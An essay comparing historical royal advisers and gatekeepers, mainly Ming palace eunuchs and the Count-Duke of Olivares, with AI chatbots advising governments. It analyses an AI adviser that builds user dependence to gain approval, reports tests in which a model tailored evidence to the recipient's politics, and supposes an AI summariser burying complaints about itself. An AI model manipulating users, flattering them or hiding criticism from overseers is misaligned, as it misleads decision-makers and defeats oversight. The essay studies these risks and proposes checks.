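# Where the history of human advisers fails to predict the power of an AI adviser

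## What gives an adviser power, and which checks limit it

An adviser gives information or recommendations to someone else, who makes the decision. Governments have always had advisers, and people have always complained that advisers end up running things. Eunuchs at the Ming court in China, the Count-Duke of Olivares in seventeenth-century Spain and the physicist Frederick Lindemann in Churchill's wartime government all shaped decisions made in someone else's name. Rivals, exhaustion, dismissal and sometimes the courts have limited such advisers' power, though not reliably. In 2025 and 2026, ministers, officials and some heads of government consulted AI chatbots on questions of state, and a single chatbot may be advising a great many other people in the same hour. It is unclear how many of the old limits still work on such an adviser.

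The principal is the person or body that receives advice and formally makes the decision. An adviser is a person or system that gives advice but has no formal authority to decide. An adviser who also controls which information or people reach the principal is a gatekeeper. De facto power is the extent to which decisions change with what the adviser says, whatever the adviser's formal role. It is not a fault in itself, since a doctor whose patients always follow sound advice has a great deal of it. A check is anything that limits this power or exposes its misuse. An AI adviser also has a provider, the company that trains, runs and can alter the system, and royal courts had no such party.

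### Formal and real authority

The standard account of how an adviser gains power comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to those who have the information. Shareholders formally control a board of directors, yet the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever projects the divisions send up.

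Their model has a principal, who makes the decision, and an agent, who advises her. They face at least three possible projects that look alike at the start, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose without knowing more. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. The agent then reports as much of what he has learned as he chooses. If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and his report makes no difference. If only the agent has, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough that his favourite is better for her, on average, than doing nothing. The agent therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e, even though he has no right to decide.

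The model also explains why principals stop checking. If the principal's best project earns her a profit of B, the agent's favourite earns her a fraction α of that on average, and the agent is informed with probability e, then finding out for herself is worth (1 − αe)B to her. With α at 0.9, that is 55 per cent of B if the agent is informed half the time and 10 per cent if he is always informed. It is therefore sensible for her to look less closely when her adviser is well informed and has broadly similar aims. But if she leaves the choice to an adviser who is always informed, he gets his favourite project and she loses an average of 10 per cent of B.

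Aghion and Tirole list conditions that move real authority down the hierarchy, such as an overloaded principal and urgent decisions. They also find that this shift has a benefit, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to gather information. That benefit is presumably smaller with an AI system, whose effort on a question does not depend on whether it expects its advice to prevail.

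An adviser can decide an outcome by reporting only part of what they know. Suppose a minister has ten options for reforming a hospital system, and an adviser presents three, from which the minister chooses freely. If the adviser knows how the minister would rank all ten, they can get any of the top eight chosen, without saying anything false, by presenting it with two that the minister likes less. Even an adviser who picked three options at random would leave out the minister's favourite seven times in ten. The minister can ask for the other seven or ask somebody else for a list, but both take time, and the minister must first suspect that options are missing.

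*AI as Strategist* extends a formal theory of business strategy to machines. In its model, an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. This result depends on the assumption that AI does well where data are plentiful but has trouble gaining credibility where judgement matters. Still, it is a reason to doubt that denying an AI the right to make decisions does much to limit its power when people believe what it says.

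### Whether information alone is harmless

Some AI safety researchers have considered limiting an AI to the role of adviser as a way to make it safer. They call a system that only answers questions an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that such a system can influence the world only through its user. The user can always decline to act on its answers.

Drexler (2019) makes the most careful case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He points out that an adviser whose reward depends on results has a reason to manipulate the client, because nothing results until the client accepts the advice. Developers could instead optimise the advice for how well things would go if the client accepted it. That expected value does not depend on how likely the client is to accept, so the adviser would gain nothing by pushing. Drexler also expects senior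 people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because there is usually time to think and a system able to make excellent decisions can just as well suggest excellent options. He warns, however, that developers competing for users may favour appealing advice over helpful advice.

The minister's short list is a problem for the optimistic half of this. Drexler describes a leader under time pressure who scans a menu of presumably excellent options and makes a gut choice, and he counts that as human control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leader is an uninformed principal, and whoever wrote the menu holds much of the real authority. Both descriptions are accurate. The important question is how the menu came about, which the leader scanning it is badly placed to know.

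Armstrong and O'Rorke observe in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfectly confined system can affect the world through its answers. They propose one oracle that is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answer, which leaves it no motive to manipulate, and another that can only choose from a limited set of answers thought to be safe. Neither design is much like a chatbot that a minister consults. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, but they also accept that its answers would inform the decisions of people who act.

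The freedom to decline advice also does little to limit an adviser's power over someone who knows nothing about the matter. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a prize behind one of N doors, where only the adviser knows which one. Following the advice improves the person's odds whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, a person who thinks the adviser is 85 per cent likely to be hostile still does better by following the advice, so the adviser determines which door opens.

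Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that calling a person "free to ignore" advice describes a single exchange, while reliance builds up over a relationship. In Oberman's model, a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice. After each exchange, ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the last message cultivated it. The system's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds dependence lowers approval a little now, because it is slightly less useful, but raises it by more later, because people who already defer rate the same answers higher. Whether building dependence increases total approval therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen.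 With no limit on length, the same formulas predict that the system will cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and stop when nearly half of the person's choices follow the advice.

This theorem describes a simplified person. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, in which the person either obeys or does what they would have done anyway. A competent minister often uses a briefing to form a plan that differs from both the advice and their original intention. The model also assumes that reliance adds approval. But the incentive resembles sycophancy, the tendency AI systems do show to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. The model is also useful for assessing remedies, because it shows that a single check at launch cannot bound a quantity that later conversations change.

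### Checks on people, and what is different about an AI

The historical reply to the claim that advice is harmless is that advisers have often dominated the people they served. The same history contains the things that stopped them:

- Rivals bring the principal the facts and options that an adviser left out.
- Limited attention caps the number of matters that one adviser can master, however much the principal trusts that adviser.
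- Ambition gives advisers a reason to protect their reputations, since a bad mistake can cost them the next post.
- Dismissal lets the principal end the relationship, and an adviser who expects it may hold back.
- Leaks and records allow outsiders to compare what an adviser said with what turned out to be true.
- Legal liability can make an adviser answer in court for the advice.

None of these checks restrains human advisers reliably, and ambition in particular has driven as much intrigue as it has prevented. The conditions they all depend on are different for an AI adviser.

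An AI adviser exists in many copies. A principal who opens another window for a second opinion may be consulting the same model, with the same gaps. It also serves many principals at once. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that, from January 2026, one National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the membership in the present tense. No person could prepare for all those meetings, but software does not tire, so fatigue does not limit it as it limited a royal favourite. Many principals may not watch the adviser more closely than one would. Aghion and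 Tirole show that when several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others.

An AI system has no career to advance or relatives to appoint to office, and it does not fear disgrace. Any bias in its advice must come from another source, such as its training or the interests of its provider, which has a reputation and revenue to protect.

The provider can also alter every copy at once, so it can correct a fault everywhere, which no monarch could do with a court full of flatterers, or introduce one. The provider, as well as the principal, then has a say in whether the adviser stays. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (July 2026) reported a warning from British lawmakers that the country's AI strategy may depend on continued access to models under US control.

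The history of human advisers can make an AI adviser seem more or less dangerous than it is. Someone who reads about court favourites and fears a machine version may be attributing to the software an ambition that it lacks. Someone who notes that most governments survived their favourites may be counting on rivals and exhaustion to limit an AI adviser when they no longer do. Some checks on an AI adviser also have no human precedent. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists resetting the system after every question, so that it cannot build up influence over its user.

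### Officials who already consult chatbots

The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch studied government use of chatbots in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for his prompts. The ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

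Both statements may be sincere, if thinking aloud does not count as official use. But a minister who asks for two or three more ideas is in much the same position as the minister with the short list, and under the ministry's interpretation, no official record of the exchange has to exist. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained, through a request, seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Most were simple. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

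AI already does gatekeeping work at lower levels of government. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the British Home Office uses two generative tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy. An official still makes the decision and holds the formal authority. Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces.

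Officials who each check only the advice they receive will miss some important problems. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from that of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. In both emails, the sender asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The model favoured strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and caution about regulation in its reply to Merz's, both with medium confidence. An official who saw only one of the replies could verify every fact in it and notice nothing wrong. AlgorithmWatch also warns that when many officials put similar prompts to chatbots, their agreement may look like consensus but come only from a shared source.

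The tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch reports other cases in which a similar switch had no such effect. The two emails also expressed different worries, so the politician's name may not be the only cause of the difference. In a companion test that isolated one detail more cleanly, the same argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 for strength when attributed to a Zurich economics institute and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. A human aide who tailored the evidence to each patron might do so for years before the patrons compared what they had been told. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check for such tailoring by changing a name, asking again and comparing the two answers.

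## Eunuchs and censors at the Ming court

Someone who suspects a chatbot of tailoring its advice can ask again under another name, but the emperors of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) had no such test. Most of what they read reached them by one route, and eunuchs, the castrated servants who staffed the palace, worked at several points along it. The dynasty's founder had abolished the post of chancellor, the minister who would otherwise have run the government. According to the textbook chapter *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, later emperors turned to secretaries and eunuchs to manage the paperwork. By the 1620s, the most powerful man at court was a eunuch who could not read.

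### The path of a memorial

An official who wanted the emperor to know or decide something wrote a memorial, a formal report to the throne. In the late Ming it usually went through five stages:

1. **Submission.** Officials in the provinces sent their memorials to the Office of Transmission, where staff opened them and checked their form. Officials in Beijing could hand theirs in at a palace gate.
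2. **Receipt in the palace.** Eunuchs took the memorial in and presented it to the emperor. They could delay it, read out only part of it or describe it in their own words.
3. **Draft reply.** The memorial went to the Grand Secretariat, a small group of senior scholar-officials, who proposed a reply on a slip of paper.
4. **Red ink.** The reply became the emperor's own once it stood on the memorial in red. The emperor wrote some replies himself, and eunuchs of the Directorate of Ceremonial, the senior palace office, wrote out the rest. They could alter the draft as they did so.
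5. **Edict.** The Offices of Scrutiny, which watched over the six ministries, copied the reply and sent it to the ministry that had to carry it out.

Drafting gave the scholars some power of their own. *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (2021), a guide to a surviving slip from 1726, during the next dynasty, notes that the staff could recommend more than one response. An emperor who picked from their drafts was in the same position as the minister with the short list.

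Eunuchs could also bypass the Grand Secretariat by delivering an "inside directive", an order straight from the palace. *Blood and History in China* (Dardess, 2002) describes a struggle over these orders that began as soon as the Tianqi emperor took the throne in 1620. Tianqi was fourteen and had difficulty with his lessons. In October a censor protested that edicts were leaving the palace in the middle of the night before the grand secretaries had drafted or even seen them. Other officials asked who had written the directives and who had applied the seal.

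The chief grand secretary, Fang Congzhe, proposed a remedy in November. During a break in the Tianqi emperor's lessons, the head of the Directorate of Ceremonial would give him the day's most important memorials. The grand secretaries would wait in a side room, ready to explain them and help with the replies. A eunuch would still decide which memorials were important. The arrangement lasted about a week, until the emperor suspended his lessons because of the cold in the draughty classroom.

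### Why emperors trusted eunuchs

Confucian scholars despised eunuchs, but emperors often found them easier company than moralising officials. Rulers also had a political reason to prefer them. A eunuch could not father heirs to put on the throne, seldom had land, troops or a great family behind him, and owed his position to the ruler's favour.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the trade-off between loyalty and competence in a ruler's advisers. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. A ruler needs a vizier, or chief minister, who can judge which threats are serious. But such a vizier can also judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and therefore when it would be worth joining one. A less able vizier cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one, and so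 is safer staying loyal.

Suppose that one plot in five would succeed, and that a vizier who joins a plot gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. A vizier who cannot judge plots would lose 2 on average by joining one (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3), so he stays loyal. Now suppose that he can judge whether a plot would succeed, and is right with probability q. When he expects a plot to succeed, the chance that it will is 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)). Joining pays once that chance exceeds three-fifths, which happens when q is above 6/7. A ruler who wants to rule out treason must therefore avoid any vizier who is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. If the ruler is weaker and two plots in five would succeed, the limit drops to about 69 per cent. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially inclined to choose mediocre, loyal subordinates.

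A eunuch has less to gain from a plot, because he cannot take the throne himself and a usurper will probably bring his own attendants. If a successful plot is worth only 1 to him, the limit in the original example rises from 86 to 92 per cent, and the ruler can safely employ an abler man. Few subordinates had worse outside options than a palace eunuch. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the ruler's chance of survival.

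In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists compared the original model to the toy model of the atom in school physics, which gives a rough idea of how things work but makes poor forecasts. The model also covers only one kind of disloyalty, treason, which here means helping to overthrow the ruler. A eunuch who ran the government in a living emperor's name had every reason to keep him on the throne, so even Wei Zhongxian, the dynasty's most notorious eunuch, counts as very loyal by this definition.

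### Wei Zhongxian and the emperor

Wei entered palace service in 1589, aged about twenty-one, and spent three decades in minor posts. In one of them he served meals to the infant Tianqi, which brought him close to the boy's wet nurse, Madame Ke. Tianqi's mother died in 1619, and his father died the following year, a few weeks after becoming emperor. The boy clung to Wei and Madame Ke, who treated him much as parents would.

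Another eunuch, Wang An, had the stronger position at first. He was an ally of the Donglin, a faction of officials who wanted to reform the government on strict Confucian lines, and Dardess calls him their main channel to the throne. The Donglin officials who later denounced eunuch power had relied on a eunuch themselves. But Wang An tried to restrain the emperor's private life, and he made enemies among the other eunuchs. In 1621 he lost his influence, and his rivals had him killed.

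Wei kept the emperor entertained by filling the palace with flowers and having trees cleared for horse races. He also joined the Directorate's "brush-holding" eunuchs, whose job was to write the red-ink replies. Since he could neither read nor write, others must have done both for him, but he could still tell the emperor what a memorial meant. In November 1622 Wen Zhenmeng, who had just come first in the palace examinations, complained in a memorial that the emperor sat at court in lifeless silence while officials trooped up and down like puppets. According to Wen's later account, which probably came from a friend inside the palace, Wei told Tianqi that Wen had called the emperor himself a puppet, and urged him to have Wen killed. A eunuch then delivered an oral order for eighty strokes of the rod. The grand secretaries and imperial tutors protested, and Wen was instead demoted and sent home.

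Wei was not all-powerful, and for a time able officials found him useful. Ye Xianggao, who became chief grand secretary in December 1621, worked through him. Ye reasoned that a grand secretary who argued with the emperor in person would damage the decorum between ruler and subject, whereas eunuchs could plead and cajole until the emperor changed his mind. The two men cooperated fairly well until 1624, and Ye often got edicts changed by objecting to drafts from the palace. Dardess accepts that somebody had to take on part of the young emperor's work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Tianqi was a principal who found out very little for himself, so real authority was bound to pass to someone. The officials complained that it had passed to someone whose work they could not inspect.

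### Yang Lian's accusation

The Censorate existed to deal with this kind of abuse. Its censors could impeach any official and had a duty to tell the emperor when he was wrong. With the supervising secretaries of the Offices of Scrutiny, they made up a corps of about 170 "speaking officials". They worked mainly through memorials, which had to pass through the palace like anyone else's.

Yang Lian, a vice censor-in-chief and member of the Donglin, understood the difficulty. He had been at the deathbed of Tianqi's father, who begged the officials there to help his son become a good ruler. By July 1624 Yang had drafted a memorial charging Wei with twenty-four crimes, including usurping the Grand Secretariat's powers, murdering Wang An and two palace women, and causing the empress to lose a child. Yang planned to read it aloud on 14 July, when Tianqi was due to appear before the assembled officials,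 so that for once the emperor would hear an accusation before any eunuch could explain it to him.

The palace cancelled the ceremony, apparently because somebody there had learned of the plan. Yang feared that a delay would give his enemies time to stop him, so he submitted the memorial at a palace gate. Dardess recounts what happened next as an inside source told it to Yang. Madame Ke and her eunuchs stayed up all night working out how to prepare the emperor. The next day at lunch they put the memorial in front of Tianqi, who may have tried to read it. Wei knelt beside him, hat in hand, and talked about how faithfully he had served Tianqi's dead mother. The emperor told him to get up and sent the memorial to the Grand Secretariat for a draft reply.

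Ye Xianggao was ill at home that day, and another grand secretary looked at the memorial and declined to draft the reply. The task fell to Wei Guangwei, who was not related to the eunuch Wei Zhongxian but was angry that Yang's memorial hinted he was the eunuch's protégé. His reply of 16 July acknowledged the memorial, reported that Wei Zhongxian had offered to resign, and kept him in his post. The palace released Yang's text two days later. When the emperor finally appeared in public on 20 July, armed guards surrounded him and the ushers had orders to let nobody speak.

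Yang had also weakened his own case. Huang Zunsu, a fellow censor, had read the draft and warned him that he had no ally inside the palace. Huang also advised him to cut the hearsay about the palace women, because an emperor who could not confirm every detail of it would reject the well-founded charges too. Yang kept it in. The reply that accompanied the released text dealt with just those charges, the eighth, ninth and tenth, and asked, fairly, how anybody outside the palace could know about such things. Wei's position made evidence about the inner palace very hard for a censor to get, which also let Wei answer any charge made without it.

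About seventy officials in Beijing and Nanjing sent memorials supporting Yang, and not one defended Wei. On 25 July the palace announced that Wei would stay. Wan Jing, a mid-level official, had accused Wei of diverting palace funds to build his own tomb. A week after the announcement, eunuchs dragged Wan through the streets to a public flogging of a hundred strokes, and he died within days. In December the palace stripped Yang and his ally Zuo Guangdou of their rank. Zuo, an assistant censor-in-chief, had prepared his own list of thirty-two crimes.

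That same month Sun Chengzong, who commanded the armies on the Manchurian frontier, tried to go around the channel. He had been Tianqi's tutor, and the emperor liked him. Sun was not convinced that Tianqi read or understood the memorials sent to him, so he set out for Beijing to see him in person. Wei Guangwei assumed that Sun was bringing an army, and Wei Zhongxian went weeping to the emperor's bedside. Sun had only an aide and some servants with him, but a few miles from the capital he received an edict, written by the new chief grand secretary, ordering him back.

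In spring 1625, the director of a prison run by the imperial guard tortured Wang Wenyan, who brokered appointments for the Donglin, and the palace received a confession that the director may have written himself. It accused Yang and Zuo of each taking 20,000 taels of silver from a general awaiting punishment for the loss of Manchurian territory. Crowds tried to stop the arrests in both men's home districts, but both men told them to go home, because even an unjust order from the emperor had to be obeyed. Word later came from the palace that the prisoners would live if they did not dispute the charges. Zuo persuaded the others to agree, and on 2 August they confessed. The reply the next day was an order for the jailers to torture Yang at intervals until he had repaid the full sum. A guard killed Yang, Zuo and a third prisoner on the night of 26 August, and the prison reported that they had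 died of illness.

Tianqi knew of the accusations against Yang, and told his grand secretaries after a lesson in September that Yang's crimes had been many. In 1621, officials had campaigned at length in memorials for him to send Madame Ke away, but he resisted because he missed her. A clear channel to the emperor might not have saved Yang, because Yang needed Tianqi to doubt two people Tianqi loved.

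### How Wei and Liu Jin fell

Tianqi died in September 1627, and his younger brother became the Chongzhen emperor. Within a week Wei offered to resign, and Chongzhen refused. Officials began to accuse Wei, and Chongzhen did not act on the first few accusations before asking for evidence. More than a hundred officials wrote to denounce Wei. In December the emperor banished him from Beijing, then ordered his arrest, and Wei hanged himself at an inn on the road south. By 1629 Chongzhen had punished 161 of Wei's associates.

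The accusers wrote memorials, as Yang had, and Wei was still in the palace when the first of them wrote. The difference was that the new emperor, Chongzhen, had no attachment to Wei and wanted to rule for himself. The Censorate had no way to put such an emperor on the throne, and most of the men who had needed one in 1624 were dead or dismissed.

More than a century earlier, the eunuch Liu Jin fell without a change of emperor. He had dominated the young Zhengde emperor's government since 1506, when senior officials tried to have him and seven other palace favourites removed. The favourites learned of the plan and went weeping to the emperor, who sided with them and put Liu in charge of the Directorate of Ceremonial. In 1510 Zhang Yong, another of the eight, returned from an expedition against a rebellious prince. A civil official on the expedition had urged him to act against Liu. Zhang handed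 the emperor a written accusation in person, and the emperor had Liu arrested within hours and then executed. Zhang succeeded because he was a eunuch himself, with his own access to the emperor and his own quarrel with Liu. Yang had no such eunuch ally in 1624, as Huang Zunsu had warned him. Wang An, the eunuch most likely to have helped, had been dead for nearly three years.

### The histories that officials wrote

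Nearly everything known about these men comes from the class of people who hated them. The official *Ming History*'s biography of Zhao Nanxing, a Donglin minister of personnel, which Dardess translates in *Zhao Nanxing*, calls his opponents "small men" and describes Wei forging one edict after another. One of these edicts dismissed the official Wei Dazhong and two others in November 1624. *Blood and History in China* attributes the same order to "the Palace", Dardess's usual phrase when he cannot say who inside was responsible. Calling an edict forged also protected the emperor's reputation, because it implied that he had never agreed to it.

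The *Ming History* tells much the same story about Liu and Wei: each brought documents to his emperor while the emperor was amusing himself, and the annoyed emperor told him to deal with them. The story may be true of one or both, or it may reflect what historians expected of a wicked eunuch. Some evidence is more favorable to Wei. Ye Xianggao, who had dealt with Wei for years, told visitors in 1624 how conscientious Wei was and doubted that the emperor would find as careful a replacement. Even Zhao's biography says that Wei admired Zhao and praised him to the emperor, until Zhao turned away a nephew whom Wei had sent with a gift.

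Several eyewitness accounts describe the cruelty in the prison, so it is not in serious doubt, though the fullest account probably came from a prisoner's brother. Bias matters more in the explanations of why it happened. Scholars who wrote about Wei blamed his character, which suited readers who already despised eunuchs. They wrote less about the system, in which anyone that close to a passive emperor would have held much the same power.

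### The palace memorial

Chongzhen tried to rule without intermediaries. Ma Zimu's (馬子木, 2025) study of how documents moved through the inner court, *晚明清初文書行政內廷路線考述*, finds that secret memorials, which could skip the Office of Transmission, came into wide use in his reign. The emperor also wrote replies himself and sent them under seal directly to a ministry, often bypassing the Offices of Scrutiny. He once told his grand secretaries that he had been doing this without showing them the drafts. Sending orders directly kept intermediaries from tampering with them, but it also excluded people who might have caught mistakes.

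The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, stopped using eunuchs to write the red-ink replies. Its emperors later developed the palace memorial, which an official wrote in his own hand, sealed and sent by messenger straight to the palace gate. The emperor wrote his comments on it in red and sent it back, sealed, by the same route. In principle, only the two of them and anyone the emperor chose to show it to knew what it contained. The Kangxi emperor (reigned 1661–1722) at first allowed only a few trusted men to send palace memorials, but most provincial governors and commanders could do so by the end of his reign. His son and successor, Yongzheng, received more than ten times as many. A palace memorial had no legal force, so once the emperor and the official had agreed on a course, the official sent a routine memorial to make the decision formal.

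This solved the problem Yang had failed to overcome, because a governor could report on a powerful person at court without that person seeing the report first. But it depended on an emperor willing to read a great deal, and at seventeen Tianqi was still working through an illustrated children's book about good and bad rulers.

New gatekeepers also appeared. Ma follows the career of one, Lasi, an imperial bodyguard who knew Mongolian and Tibetan. In the 1700s he handled nearly every document about Mongolia and Tibet. When the Panchen Lama and the ruler of Tibet sent letters, the Grand Secretariat translated them, and Lasi corrected the translations before the emperor saw them. By 1721 he seems to have had final approval of at least some of the replies. Ma gives no sign that Lasi abused this position, which he held because the emperor needed someone to tell him what the letters said.

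### What carries over to an AI

Emperors chose eunuchs partly because they seemed to have no separate ambitions, and people find AI advisers reassuring for a similar reason. At the Ming court, this apparent lack of ambition did little to limit the power eunuchs gained from handling documents. An AI that summarises a minister's post, like the Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews, is in the position Wei was in when he told Tianqi about the puppets. Wei had a motive for misreporting Wen's memorial, but an AI can misattribute a phrase without one, and the minister who relies on its summary will be just as misinformed.

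The comparison with AI fails on how eunuchs used their power. Castration stopped them from fathering heirs but left nearly all their other human motives. Wei had a daughter from before he entered the palace, and nephews who ran errands for him; fourteen of his relatives received titles or hereditary military posts. He quarrelled with rival eunuchs, built a political following and began a tomb on an imperial scale. A chatbot has no family to promote. The Ming court is no evidence on whether copies of the same model would favour one another, or help one another against the people they serve, because its eunuchs conspired for human reasons.

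Yang's failure applies more directly to an AI adviser, because it does not depend on what the gatekeeper wants. Suppose a department uses an AI to sort and summarise letters from the public, and some of the letters complain about the AI's summaries. If the system ranks those complaints as low priority or blends them into a line about "concerns over service quality", the people in charge will not learn that anything is wrong. This is true whether the system was protecting itself or was simply bad at recognising that kind of complaint. An auditor whose findings reach the minister only through the same summaries has the same problem as the Censorate.

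Any government can use the Qing remedy, a route on which the official reads the original and no AI handles it first. As in the eighteenth century, this takes up the reader's time, and an AI translator on that route would be another Lasi. But a modern department can also run a test that Yang could not. It can write a hundred complaints about the AI, mix them in with the ordinary post, and count how many reach the minister with their meaning intact.

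## The Count-Duke of Olivares and the limits of one man's attention

Gaspar de Guzmán, Count-Duke of Olivares, tried to read all of his state papers, whereas Wei Zhongxian could not read the papers that made him powerful. Olivares dominated the government of Philip IV of Spain from 1622 until January 1643. When he took power, the monarchy included Portugal, Milan, Naples, the southern Netherlands and much of the Americas. Nobody could keep up with the business of all these places, and Olivares wore himself out trying. The person reading an AI adviser's advice would still tire, even though the adviser would not.

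### Royal favourites

A royal favourite was a courtier whom a monarch trusted above all others and allowed to direct much of the government. Such men had no army or party, as Rogers (1999) points out in *Scapegoats of history*, and the prince who had raised them could ruin them at any moment. Olivares, Cardinal Richelieu in France and the Duke of Buckingham in England all held this position in the 1620s.

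One explanation for so many favourites is that inheritance kept producing kings unfit for the work. The French historian Jean Bérenger thought instead that favourites arose because the state had become so complex that somebody had to stand between the ruler and everyone else. Patrick Collinson, who describes this argument in the London Review of Books, adds that Olivares disliked the Spanish words for a favourite and preferred to be called a minister.

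J. H. Elliott, the British historian who spent decades studying Olivares, also stresses the machinery of government. In *El Olivares de Marañón* (2013), he argues that by the seventeenth century even a well-meaning king could not govern without help, and the favourite took over the daily business. But people still expected a king to rule in person. Olivares therefore did the work of a prime minister while keeping his place by a courtier's methods, once kissing Philip's chamber pot when the young prince rebuked him.

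### Government by paper and committee

Philip was fifteen when he became king in 1621, and Olivares had served in his household since 1615. The new king had papers needing his signature sent to Olivares first, which made Olivares a gatekeeper as well as an adviser.

About a dozen councils in Madrid handled public affairs, and they sent the king their advice in a great many papers called *consultas*. A 1986 review of Elliott's biography in The New York Review of Books said that a king could do without a favourite only if he was willing to become a martyr to paperwork, as Philip IV's grandfather Philip II had been. Olivares took on the paperwork for Philip IV. He stuck documents in his belt and hatband, and one unfriendly diplomat thought he looked like a scarecrow, according to Peter Burke's 1987 review in the London Review of Books. *Memoriales y cartas del Conde Duque de Olivares* (Elliott,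 de la Peña and Negredo, 2013) describes an instruction he wrote for his secretaries in October 1624, in which he tried to put the handling of his business in order.

The councils were slow and suspicious of reform, so Olivares worked around them with smaller committees called juntas. He used far more of them than Philip II had. An early one was the Junta de Armadas, a committee for the fleets, which he revived in January 1622, according to the Real Academia de la Historia's *Gaspar de Guzmán y Pimentel Rivera y Velasco de Tovar*. By the 1630s his friends, relatives and clients dominated the juntas, as Elliott's *Olivares, Gaspar De Guzmán Y Pimentel, Count of (1587–1645)* recounts. The juntas gave the government some of the direction it had lacked and often shut the councils out of important matters.

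It is easy to exaggerate how much Olivares decided alone. The physician Gregorio Marañón, in his famous 1936 biography, counted the decision to resume war with the Dutch in 1621 as Olivares's first mistake. Elliott replies that the councils had debated the question for two years, and that Olivares was not yet a member of the Council of State when the government decided it. He favoured the war, as did many others. If the government would have gone to war whatever he said, the decision is not evidence of his de facto power.

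### Overload, illness and the nobles

Olivares complained that he was "tied to the oar", like a galley slave. Every year he had to bargain with bankers for the money to pay armies in several countries. News from Flanders could be three months old when it reached him. Elliott suggests, according to The New York Review of Books, that Olivares's long speeches and muddled memoranda often hid an inability to decide central questions.

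Olivares was often ill, and he swung between elation and despair. Marañón put this down to a temperament that went with a stocky build, a theory fashionable in the 1930s. Elliott finds the explanation unnecessary for a man who received news from all over the world, most of it bad. Richelieu, who was thin and therefore the opposite type in that theory, also had rages and collapsed under strain.

Exhaustion did not simply reduce Olivares's power. Because he had eliminated his rivals, the king had no one to replace him as chief minister and worried when he repeatedly threatened to retire on grounds of health. The work Olivares could not do himself went to loyal subordinates, such as Jerónimo de Villanueva, whom Elliott calls his *éminence grise*, rather than back to the king. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an overloaded principal loses real authority to a better-informed agent, applies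 both to Philip and Olivares and to Olivares and his subordinates.

There were also too few of those men. Olivares complained that he had no *cabezas* ("heads"), people able enough to be trusted with great affairs, and he had made the shortage worse by filling the juntas with sycophants. Even a clear decision might have no effect. Elliott and colleagues write that in the early 1630s he had to repeat royal orders again and again, and people still did not carry out some of them.

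The great nobles had used the councils to build up their family fortunes, and they resented a minister who bypassed the councils and promoted his own relatives. When the king fell seriously ill in 1627, a group of them planned to contest his will so that Olivares would not control a regency, but the king recovered. By excluding people, Olivares also lost information. In 1640 Catalonia rose against the royal army billeted there, and Portugal broke away six months later. News of the Catalan revolt stunned Madrid, where a "tight little circle of overworked officials and palace sycophants", as Elliott called it, made the decisions.

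In January 1643 the king let Olivares, who was worn out, retire. Olivares died in semi-exile two and a half years later. The government set up a new junta to recommend which of his juntas to abolish first, and went on to abolish many of them, according to *Councils and juntas in early modern Madrid* (Oxford University Press, 2017).

Exhaustion explains at most part of Olivares's fall, since military failure and two revolts might have brought down a minister in perfect health. It was also a poor check on his power, because it took twenty years to work, and during that time a tired man was making decisions for millions of people. The evidence is also thinner than a biography of more than seven hundred pages suggests. Fires in 1794 and 1795 destroyed most of Olivares's papers, and the picture of a tyrant who controlled a feeble king owes much to his enemies and to ambassadors who repeated their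 claims.

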